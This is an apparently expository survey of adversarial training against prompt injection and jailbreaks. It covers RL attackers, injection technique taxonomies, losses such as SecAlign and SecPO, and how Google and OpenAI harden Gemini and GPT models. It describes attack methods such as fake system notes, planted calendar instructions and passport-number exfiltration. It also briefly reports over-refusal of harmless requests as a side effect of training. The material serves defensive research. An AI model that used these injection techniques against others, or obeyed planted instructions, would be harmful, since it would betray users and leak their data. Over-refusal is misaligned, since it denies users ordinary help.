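Redwood tried training an attacker with RL in 2022 and gave up. It had no program that could reliably recognise an injury, so it rewarded the attacker for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. The classifiers often disagreed because one had wrongly flagged a harmless snippet, and the attacker kept producing similar text.

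RL attackers have since become much stronger, but their attacks can still be repetitive. When Damianakis and Psounis ran the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* on AgentDojo, it succeeded in 42.6% of scenarios on the first attempt. Over 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority.

### Validity and strength

An adversarial input is valid if a real attacker could have sent it. In the calendar example, an outsider can write one entry but can't edit the user's request or the system prompt, so a valid attack changes only that entry. *GPT-Red* (2026) applies this rule by letting the attacking model edit only a designated part of the input.

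The Gray Swan contest let entrants insert text in one marked place, but they also saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would rarely know this, so the success rates don't show how often real attacks work. The entrants' text can still be useful for training, because an outsider could have written it.

Redwood had a looser standard for which inputs counted as valid. Contractors could edit the final sentence as well as the opening, even though the story-writing model produced that sentence in the real system. This made failures easier to find, but some of them might never have occurred in use.

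A strong input makes the current model fail. Training on an input the model already handles correctly corrects little. Most raw contest data is weak in this sense. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct entries in two earlier contests achieved their goal.

An attack's strength also depends on the target model. The template that worked in 10.4% of AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B worked in 4.1% of a smaller sample against Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer commercial model. None of the four adaptive attackers that Damianakis and Psounis ran succeeded in more than 6.2% of that sample. As models improve, developers have to keep looking for new attacks, and each one is harder to find. If they also use attacks as tests, they need to keep those attacks out of the training set.

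### Variety of technique

Two attacks can share no words and still use the same technique. For example, an outsider who wants an assistant to write a calendar summary in rhyme could phrase that order in a hundred ways. A false note saying that the user always prefers rhyme is a different technique, because it gives the assistant a reason to comply. A model trained to resist all hundred orders might still act on the note.

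He and colleagues found that adversarial training on attacks with little variety can make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. They added attacks from an RL attacker to a model's adversarial training, but most of these followed two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Early attempts to encourage variety rewarded attackers for text whose tokens or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) differed from those of their previous attacks. An attacker can earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding an irrelevant opening. *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that greater distance between texts doesn't guarantee different strategies. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 jailbreak method, instead looked for an attack for each combination of risk and attack style. A method by He and colleagues builds a dictionary of strategies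 from earlier attacks and rewards the attacker for strategies the dictionary doesn't cover.

These methods define variety differently, which makes them hard to compare. In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis proposed PIAtlas, a common list of 34 injection techniques in six classes. Each class covers one part of the planted text that an attacker can vary without changing the request. A language model labelled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a defended email assistant. One template can belong to several classes.

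| What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Where the text seems to come from | 35% | 76% |
| How easily a filter can read it | 5% | 69% |
| The reason for complying | 29% | 67% |
| The situation or role | 14% | 4% |
| The form of the answer | 8% | 12% |

Contestants facing a live defence disguised the source and hid the instruction far more often than the benchmark writers did. The table shows what people tried, whether or not it worked, and most contest entries failed. It still suggests that a training set built from common benchmarks would leave out much of what attackers do.

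AutoPI, the attack program from the same researchers, writes an attack for every entry on the list and then revises the ones that fail. Against Qwen3.6-35B, its successful attacks covered 31 of the 34 techniques, while none of the three rival programs covered more than 22. Working this way, AutoPI succeeded in only 42.9% of scenarios, compared with 84.1% for the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* with the same amount of compute. A developer who chose a program by success rate alone would therefore get a training set that covers fewer techniques.

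Damianakis and Psounis also measured how much the techniques in two successful attacks overlap. If the attacks use the sets of techniques $A$ and $B$, the distance between them is

$$1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two attacks each use two techniques and have one in common, they share one of three techniques, so their distance is 0.67. The average distance was 0.75 for AutoPI and 0.33 for the attacker from *Climbing the Hill*. AutoPI's average is higher partly because its attacks usually combine fewer techniques, which leaves less room for overlap.

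AutoPI also has an advantage because it is scored with the same list that guides it. When the researchers compared 98 successes from each program, its lead over the best rival shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure based on embeddings, which doesn't use the list, that rival matched or beat AutoPI over the full set of scenarios, but AutoPI led on those that the standard template had failed to break. The researchers didn't train a model on the attacks, so it is unknown how much robustness the extra variety would add.

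## Training on the inputs that made it fail

Adversarial training makes the search for failures part of training itself. Madry and colleagues proposed the standard formula in 2017 for image classifiers. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), state it as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in T(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

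$x$ is an input, $y$ is the right output, $f_\theta$ is the model and $L$ is its loss. The attacker changes the input by $\delta$, chosen from the set of allowed changes $T(x)$. The inner part searches for the allowed change that gives the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that changed input. After each adjustment, a different change can give the highest loss, so the search has to continue throughout training.

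For a picture, $\delta$ is a slight change to each pixel. The gradient gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, and a few steps usually produce a strong attack. Text doesn't allow slight changes, because an attacker can only swap one whole token for another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token sequences. The gradient can help find promising swaps, but the attacker still has to run the model on many candidates to see which ones work.

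Gradient search usually takes too much compute to use in training. Gong, Wang and colleagues' *LocalAlign* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning against prompt injection took about 5 GPU hours and estimates that a gradient search for every training example would take about 31,928, more than 6,000 times as long.

Developers therefore approximate the inner search. Some collect attacks once and reuse them, some run a limited search with a language model, and some alter the numbers inside the model instead of the words in the input. The model then learns to resist the attacks the search found, which may be much weaker than the strongest possible ones.

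### Choosing the target and the signal

The right output $y$ can be a refusal for a jailbreak, but for an indirect injection it is the answer the user would have received without the attack. In the calendar example, where a planted line asks for the summary in rhyme, let $x_{\text{clean}}$ be the request with the original calendar and $x_{\text{inj}}$ the same request with the planted line added to the calendar. The developer can run the model on $x_{\text{clean}}$ before training and save its plain summary as $y_w$, so nobody has to write a demonstration by hand.

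StruQ trains the model to imitate that answer when the planted line is present:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})$$

This is the ordinary SFT loss on a contaminated input, and training includes clean inputs too. StruQ also uses reserved tokens to separate the user's instruction from the data, and its software stops outsiders from inserting those tokens.

The StruQ loss makes the plain summary more likely but doesn't directly penalise the rhyme. SecAlign adds a rejected answer, $y_l$, which is what the model writes when someone gives it the planted instruction directly. It then applies DPO, which depends on how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. Let

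$$m_\theta(x)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

so that a higher $m_\theta$ means a stronger preference for the plain summary, and let $m_{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[m_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-m_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{inj}})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to prefer the plain summary more strongly than the reference does. According to Gong and colleagues, SecAlign is markedly more robust than StruQ. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, puts the injection at the beginning or end of the data at random, so that the model can't simply learn to ignore one position.

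RL lets the model write its own answer to the contaminated input and scores the result. *PIPETTE* gives the reward for an agent as

$$r = u\,(1-a)$$

where $u$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and $a$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's, and both are otherwise 0. A plain summary earns 1, while a rhyming summary or no summary at all earns 0. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show whether the agent obeyed the attacker or gave up.

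SecOPD, another 2026 method, gives more detailed feedback. The model answers the contaminated input, and a teacher model given the clean input provides a target for each token. Like RL, this trains the model on its own answers.

Developers can also make the rejected answer harder to tell from the right one. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a "True" or "False" answer to whether a forecast is sunny, and the correct answer is "True". In Meta-SecAlign's training data, the planted instruction might ask for a multiplication, so the model learns to prefer "True" to "98". In LocalAlign, a language model instead writes a planted question about rain, to which the answer is "False", so the model being trained has to reject an answer that would look normal to the user. Writing each planted question takes only a prompt and one run of a language model, with no token search.

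LocalAlign starts with a Meta-SecAlign model and gives more weight to training examples whose rejected answer is close to the correct one. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, fixed attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 7.0% against LocalAlign. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded 56.0% and 9.0% of the time, respectively.

### Changing the numbers inside the model

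A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Embeddings can change slightly even though words can't, so the method for pictures works on them. Continuous adversarial training adds a small perturbation to every embedding in the prompt. For a jailbreak, a program starts with a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$, and repeatedly adjusts the perturbation to make that answer more likely:

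$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log \pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of each step, and a limit on the length of $\delta$ keeps the altered embeddings close to the originals. Xhonneux and colleagues take ten steps, then update the model with a loss of three terms:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log \pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

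The first term makes a refusal $y$ more likely under attack, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third is the SFT loss on an ordinary request $x'$ with a helpful answer $y'$. Without the third term, a model can learn to refuse everything. This method is called CAT. A second version, CAPO, replaces the three terms with a preference loss and needs no ordinary requests.

CAT and CAPO took 3.2 seconds to update a 7-billion-parameter model on one batch, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2, an earlier method that ran a token search during training.

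Training on altered embeddings also protected models against attacks written in words. On Mistral 7B, CAT cut the success rate of GCG, a gradient search for a string of tokens to append, from 87.5% to 17.5%. It cut the success rate of PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, only from 90% to 77.5%, while CAPO cut it to 7.5%. Each rate comes from 40 harmful requests, so one request changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. The same fine-tuning without perturbations, tested on another model, didn't improve robustness, so the perturbations were necessary.

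They also found that the model trained with R2D2 had learned to refuse commands in general, including "Tell me a story", but would answer both harmless and harmful requests that began "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, such as those beginning "Tell me". The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands, while the same base model trained with CAT answered 97.5%. The version trained with CAPO was more robust than the CAT version but answered only 72.5%.

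Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the model, to its layers' activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a version that perturbs the activations to make a chosen harmful answer more likely and a harmless one less likely. The model is then trained to do the reverse with the perturbation still in place. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a setup that perturbs the embeddings and three deeper layers, taking 16 steps to find each perturbation and then four to update the model.

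If the program always aims at a fixed harmful answer, the model practises against only one kind of failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, try to produce many kinds without choosing any answers in advance. They perturb an early layer in 512 directions and measure how each one shifts the activations in a later layer, on average over a batch of harmful requests. If $c_k$ is the shift caused by direction $k$, the program adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm

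$$\big\|[c_1,\dots,c_K]\big\|_*$$

This number grows when the shifts are large and when they point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 give 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. Some of the directions found in this search made the model comply directly, while others made it answer in another language, as a character or in code. The researchers then trained the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction and to keep its original answers to ordinary requests.

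The table shows their results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The attack rows give the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 100, not an attack success rate.

| | Original model | Fixed harmful target | Varied directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| TAP, a search by a language model | 34.3 | 17.7 | 11.6 |
| Requests disguised as code | 23.3 | 19.9 | 6.3 |
| Borderline harmless requests refused | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |

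Training against a fixed target barely helped with requests disguised as code, while training against varied directions reduced the score by nearly three-quarters. Both methods increased over-refusal. Training against the 64 most dissimilar directions protected the model as well as training against all 512, so variety mattered more than number. The three models in the study were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so larger, newer models may respond differently.

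The benefit hasn't carried over to prompt injection. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) added optimised embeddings to the injections in Llama 3.1 8B's training data, trying six combinations of embedding position and number of optimisation steps. Fixed attacks then succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on ordinary text injections. One combination also cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 46.7% to 25.9%. The researchers went back to searching for attacks made of words.

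### SecPO: a safer reference and stronger attacks

Meta-SecAlign resists the fixed attacks it was tested on, but recent adaptive attacks succeed against it more than 95% of the time. Chen, Peng and colleagues trace this weakness to one fault in the loss and another in the training attacks.

The fault in the loss comes from the reference model. Under certain assumptions, DPO is equivalent to maximising a reward minus a penalty:

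$$r(x_{\text{inj}},y)\;-\;\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}})\big)$$

The penalty grows as the model's answers move away from those of $\pi_{\text{undef}}$, the undefended model it started from. This makes sense when the starting model behaves well and developers want to preserve its skills. But on a contaminated calendar, the undefended model tends to write the rhyme, so the penalty pushes the trained model toward the rhyme while the reward pushes it away.

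A better reference would be a model that ignores every injection and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. No such model exists, but its answers on the training data are easy to find. On a contaminated calendar, it would answer as if the planted line were absent. On a clean calendar, it would answer as the undefended model does. Therefore

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}})=\pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

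The developer added the injection, so the clean version is available. SecPO simply gives the reference model that version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[m_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-m_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{clean}})]\big)$$

To see the effect, suppose that the undefended model's $m_{\text{ref}}$ is −20 with the planted line and 30 without it. DPO compares the trained model's $m_\theta$ with −20, and SecPO compares it with 30. The strength of the push towards the summary is $\sigma(-\beta(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}}))$. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, it changes as follows:

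| Trained model's $m_\theta$ on the contaminated calendar | Push with DPO | Push with SecPO |
|---|---|---|
| −20, at the start | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.12 |

DPO has almost stopped increasing $m_\theta$ by the time it reaches 20, although the preference is still weaker than it was on the clean calendar, while SecPO keeps increasing it. A higher learning rate wouldn't have the same effect, because SecPO strengthens the training update most on examples where the injection changed the undefended model's preference most. In a training run on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the hijacked answers to about −400, and SecPO to about −700.

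CAPO had already used a similar reference in 2024. Its reference model also receives the prompt without the attack, because Xhonneux and colleagues found that including the attack made training unstable. SecPO applies this idea to prompt injection and gives a reason for it.

The other fault was that Meta-SecAlign trained only on injections made from a fixed template. SecPO instead attacked the model throughout training. For each example in a batch, a Gemini model wrote eight versions of the injection, the model being trained responded to them, and a second Gemini model scored how far each had succeeded. The first Gemini model used the scores to write the next eight. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, SecPO added the highest-scoring version to the training example. This is a limited form of the inner search in the min-max formula. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 19,157 examples took 18 hours on 16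 H200 chips.

In one example from the resulting training data, the user asks for a program that finds the prime numbers in a range, and the input data gives the range as 4 to 20. The optimised injection repeats the user's request, then adds a fake system note that requires an anagram of "fire" as a final check. The preferred answer contains only the program, while the rejected answer gives the anagram, "rife".

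The next table separates the effects of the two changes on Llama 3.1 8B. Every attack in it differs from the one used in training. Genetic search and TAP had up to 800 attempts per case, and PISmith, an attacker trained with RL, had ten.

| | Template attacks, DPO | Stronger attacks, DPO | Stronger attacks, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 1.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
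| TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Average score on six ordinary benchmarks | 47.3% | 47.1% | 47.5% |

Both changes helped a great deal against adaptive attacks, and the average benchmark score moved by less than half a point. The adaptive tests used 1,024 cases, so chance can't explain differences of this size. A team that tested only fixed attacks would have seen almost no difference between the three models. The table has no column for the SecPO loss with template attacks, so it doesn't show how much the loss alone would help against adaptive attacks.

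The researchers then trained Qwen3.6 27B, a larger and newer model, on the saved attacks instead of searching for new ones. Genetic search succeeded 93.7% of the time after training on template attacks, 60.9% after training on the saved attacks, and 13.3% when the researchers also used the SecPO loss. The loss made more difference here, perhaps because the saved attacks had been written against another model. Adding the stronger attacks to SecOPD's training data, with nothing else changed, cut the success rate against that defence from 86.7% to 34.4%.

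None of the training examples involved an agent using tools, but the protection carried over to agents. In 80 AgentDojo cases, genetic search succeeded 78.8% of the time against the Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen3.6 27B and 8.8% against the SecPO version.

Many of the attacks that still work present the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own. In another set of agent tests, the agent completed the user's task as well as the attacker's in 75 of the 140 successful attacks. The rejected answers in training respond only to the planted instruction, so the model gets little direct practice at rejecting an answer that carries out both tasks. SecPO also needs software that labels which text is trusted, and the researchers tested it only with reasoning switched off.

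### PIPETTE: more attacks, weaker defence

SecPO searches for new attacks as the model changes. Collecting a set of attacks beforehand is simpler. *PIPETTE*, from November 2026, describes a test of collecting them from the attacker that succeeds most often.

The researchers ran two attackers trained with RL, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark. Against Qwen3 4B, RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.4% of the pairs and produced 4,282 working injections, while PISmith succeeded on 68.8% and produced 7,132. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the two produced similar numbers of injections, 1,671 for RL-Hammer and 1,783 for PISmith.

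They then trained each model on each set in two ways. For SFT, they recorded the original model's actions on the clean task and trained the model to repeat them when a tool returned contaminated text. For RL, they used the reward $u(1-a)$. Both methods also included clean tasks.

The trained agents were tested on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo with three attacks not used in training: a fixed attack that imitates the markings between messages, TAP, and genetic search. The worst-case attack success rate (ASR) in the table is the highest of the three. Benign utility is the share of 97 clean tasks that a model completed, which was 61.9% for the original Qwen model and 40.2% for the original Llama model.

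| Model and training | RL-Hammer set: worst-case ASR | PISmith set: worst-case ASR | RL-Hammer set: benign utility | PISmith set: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, SFT | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, RL | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.9% | 25.8% |

The larger PISmith set gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but with only 40 pairs, each pair counts for 2.5 points. PISmith trailed by eight pairs for Qwen with RL, but by only two for Llama with SFT and one for Llama with RL, and it led by one pair in the remaining setting. The experiment shows that a more successful attacker doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it is too small to show that such an attacker usually makes the defence worse.

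SFT differed from RL more consistently, with lower worst-case ASR and lower benign utility in all four settings. The loss of utility was severe for Llama, which completed 40.2% of clean tasks before SFT and about 16% after. This may explain part of SFT's apparent robustness, because an agent that rarely finishes anything has fewer chances to carry out an attacker's task. The researchers suggest that SFT can teach an agent to abandon a task whenever a tool returns text that sounds like an order. SFT trains on recorded actions, so the agent gets no feedback when it does this. RL does give feedback, but its single score is the same whether the agent gives up or obeys the attacker.

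### PIPETTE's remedy

The researchers think the larger set helped so little because PISmith had found more places to use the same few strategies. To check, they built a dictionary of the strategies in each set and had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well each dictionary explained the unfamiliar fixed attack. For Qwen3 4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two updates of the dictionary. This support is tentative because nobody has compared the language model's scores with human judgments.

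PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward for strategies that its dictionary doesn't yet explain:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = a\,(1-E)$$

Here $a$ is again 1 if the attack succeeds, and $E$ is the dictionary's score for that attack. A failed attack gets no reward, however unusual it is, and a successful attack that only rewords an old one gets almost none, because $E$ is close to 1. The program rebuilds the dictionary during training but keeps the old strategies in it, so the attacker gets almost no reward for returning to them.

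Training on this attacker's set gave the lowest worst-case ASR in all four settings:

| Model and training | Worst-case ASR | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, SFT | 2.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, RL | 20.0% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 5.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL | 10.0% | 35.1% |

Size may be a reason as well as variety, since this set was also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen and 2,112 for Llama. SFT still made the models more robust than RL did, and still reduced their utility more.

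To recover the lost utility, the researchers also changed the training. A short round of SFT first teaches the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's goal. RL then rewards both the outcome and the checks.

They also added a reward for individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly which text was planted. After the agent has written an action, the same model computes the probability of each of its tokens twice, once with a note telling it to ignore the planted text ($z^+$) and once with a note telling it to obey ($z^-$). The reward for token $y_j$ is based on

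$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H, z^+, y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H, z^-, y_{<j})}$$

where $H$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far. Suppose the agent begins a plain summary of the calendar with a token that has a probability of 0.6 under the first note and 0.1 under the second. The logarithm of their ratio is 1.79, so training strengthens that choice. A token that leads towards the rhyme would get a negative value. The agent therefore learns which parts of its action served the user, even if the whole attempt failed. The notes aren't needed after training.

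The researchers added these parts one at a time for Qwen3 4B, using the same set of attacks. The attacked columns come from 420 task pairs with the fixed attack.

| Training | ASR | User's task completed under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| RL on the outcome | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the token reward as well | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

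RL on the outcome accounted for most of the fall in attack success. The checks mainly helped the agent finish its work under attack, and the token reward mainly helped on clean tasks. The gains on clean tasks were small, with the last step raising the number completed from 59 to 63 out of 97.

The full method also worked on larger models. Genetic search succeeded in 70.0% of the 40 test pairs against the original Qwen3.6 27B, 30.0% against SecOPD and 5.0% against PIPETTE. Under that attack, the PIPETTE agent completed the user's task 90.0% of the time, down from 97.5% for the original. These figures can't be compared directly with SecPO's, because the attacker here was a 4-billion-parameter model that made at most 248 attempts per pair, while SecPO faced a much stronger attacker and up to 800 attempts.

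PIPETTE collects all its attacks against the original model, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only after training. A second round of attacks against the hardened model could find them, but the researchers expect this to be difficult because their attacker learns by RL and may succeed too rarely against that model to learn.

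## How Google, OpenAI and Anthropic harden released models

The work on SecPO and PIPETTE used open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do similar work on the models they sell, where training on attacks is one part of a long post-training run. Google and OpenAI have described their procedures in some detail. Anthropic publishes extensive test results but says much less about training.

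### Google: training Gemini 2.5 on stolen passport numbers

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist planted text meant to steal private data. In a typical test, a user mentions a passport number and later in the conversation asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar entry. An outsider wrote the email or entry and included text meant to make Gemini pass the number on through a tool call. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes the intended call with the correct number.

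The attacker doesn't know the number or the conversation, so a single planted text has to work in many different conversations. The researchers wrote 2,000 synthetic conversations for each scenario and kept some for testing. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test conversations in which the attacker's best text worked.

Four programs wrote the attacks:

- Actor-Critic uses one model to propose a text and another to suggest improvements, guided by the probability Gemini gives to the harmful call.
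- Beam Search starts with a plain request, adds random tokens to the end, and keeps those that make the harmful call more likely.
- TAP uses a language model to rewrite the text and sees only Gemini's output. A jailbreak version of TAP has a judge score each answer, but here the number either leaked or didn't. The researchers therefore counted how many edits would turn Gemini's output into the call the attacker wanted, which gives credit for near misses.
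- Linear Generation shows a model some successful attacks and asks it to adapt them to new situations. It can produce thousands of attacks, while each of the other programs produced fewer than 20 in a test.

At least one of the first three programs found a text that worked against undefended Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of test conversations in every scenario. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to find.

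To build the training set, the researchers generated varied conversations involving many tools and kinds of private data. They then used attacks from the first three programs as seeds for Linear Generation and kept the new attacks that fooled the model. To produce the target responses, they added a warning against revealing private information to the end of each conversation containing an attack, then ran the model on it. They kept the responses in which the attack failed and used another model to remove any that followed the planted text or neglected the user's request.

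Fine-tuning on these answers teaches Gemini to respond the same way without the warning. Because the model generated the answers itself, they were close to what it would have written anyway, which the researchers hoped would protect its other skills. Shenfeld and colleagues' work on forgetting suggests that this was a sensible choice. Google also applied reinforcement learning.

The training set included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows the attack success rate for stealing a passport number from the Flash versions of both models. The attacks were optimised separately against each.

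| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average. Attacks using random tokens almost stopped working, but those using fluent text remained effective, especially with the calendar tool. TAP's best attacks were also no harder to find, taking 2,160 queries in each scenario against Gemini 2.5, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 against Gemini 2.0.

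Gemini 2.5 is both more capable and adversarially trained, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training. Shi and colleagues think the extra capability probably made the fluent attacks more effective, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow planted ones better. If so, the training helped more than the table suggests.

Before running the new attacks, the researchers tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that weren't in the training set. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at this easier test.

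The warning used to write the training answers can also protect the finished model. In the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. Most of the protection in this scenario therefore came from one added instruction. Google can't simply add it everywhere, because some users want their assistant to send a passport number to, say, a travel agent.

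The researchers cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, as evidence that the training did little harm. The score was on par with those of other top models. However, LMArena tests general chat, so the score doesn't measure whether Gemini became too suspicious of emails that contain legitimate instructions. Google also protects the released product with safeguards outside the model, which these tests left out.

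### OpenAI: ranking instructions by authority

OpenAI's approach begins with the instruction hierarchy, which its researchers proposed in 2024. As the *GPT-Red* paper explains, the hierarchy ranks parts of the input by privilege, with system messages first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the output of tools. OpenAI trains its models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict.

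The same ranking covers both kinds of prompt injection. A calendar entry reaches the model as tool output, so a planted instruction to rhyme ranks below the user's request for a plain summary. Similarly, the cooking app's limit on topics outranks a user's request for help with a crossword.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain in *IH-Challenge* why this is difficult to teach. Some conflicts are subtle, and a model can learn to refuse too often instead of learning the ranking. A model can also break a high-ranking rule because it lacks the skill to follow it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the system message requires valid JSON (a structured data format) and the user asks for 50 nested levels. The model may lose count of the brackets and produce invalid JSON even if it ranks the two instructions correctly.

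IH-Challenge is a set of RL tasks designed with these problems in mind. Each task has a rule in a high-ranking message and an empty slot in a lower-ranking one, which an attacking model fills. The rules, such as never revealing a PIN, are simple enough for a program to check. The attacking model generates new attacks during training, so the model being trained doesn't just learn to resist a fixed list.

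Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% on 16 benchmarks, which included attacks by people and kinds of test that weren't in the training data. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, while the model became more helpful on general safety tests and lost little capability. This comparison is cleaner than Google's because both versions start from the same model.

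Rules checked by a program can still be ambiguous, and OpenAI's attacking models often exploited this. In one example, a system message banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The program counted Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker won without exposing a real fault in the model under attack.

### GPT-Red: training the attacker and defenders together

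To keep the attacks changing as the target learns, OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, a form of RL in which an attacker and its opponents improve together. One round works as follows:

1. The software picks a task, such as summarising today's calendar, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could write, such as the description of one event, and gives GPT-Red a goal.
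3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the draft. It can usually see the user's latest message and the original text at that place. Sometimes it also sees the defender's full response.
4. GPT-Red submits one final attack. The software discards the practice runs and checks that the attack is valid.
5. The software inserts the attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
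6. RL updates both models according to their rewards.

The rewards differ between tasks. For a typical indirect injection, they amount roughly to

$$r_{\text{attacker}} = v\,a, \qquad r_{\text{defender}} = u\,(1-a)$$

where $v$ is 1 if the attack is valid, and $u$ and $a$ record the user's and the attacker's success, as in PIPETTE's reward. Neither model earns anything if the defender resists the attack but abandons the task. In direct injections, the rewards are often symmetrical, so one model wins when the other loses.

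The practice runs in step 3 make the attacker more efficient. On IH-Challenge tasks, a model that could revise its attack succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, especially when both had many attempts.

OpenAI also tested whether the attacker needs to keep learning. It trained smaller GPT-5-series defenders against three attackers: a model with fixed weights, a model with fixed weights that could practise on the defender, and a model trained by self-play. Self-play produced the fastest improvement and the defender most robust to attacks kept out of training.

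During these runs, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist an approach, and the attacker then switched to another. Early attacks were simple, such as telling the defender to ignore its instructions, and later ones were more elaborate. Adapting the attacks during training addresses the weakness in PIPETTE, which collects all its attacks before the target starts to change. OpenAI also trained an attacker against a defender that didn't learn, but that attacker did well mainly against the defender it had trained with and tended to repeat itself.

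### Why GPT-Red faced several defenders

Early versions of GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attack when they faced only one defender. PIPETTE dealt with the same problem by rewarding new strategies, while OpenAI varied the defenders. If defenders have different weaknesses, an attacker does better by probing each one than by relying on one kind of attack.

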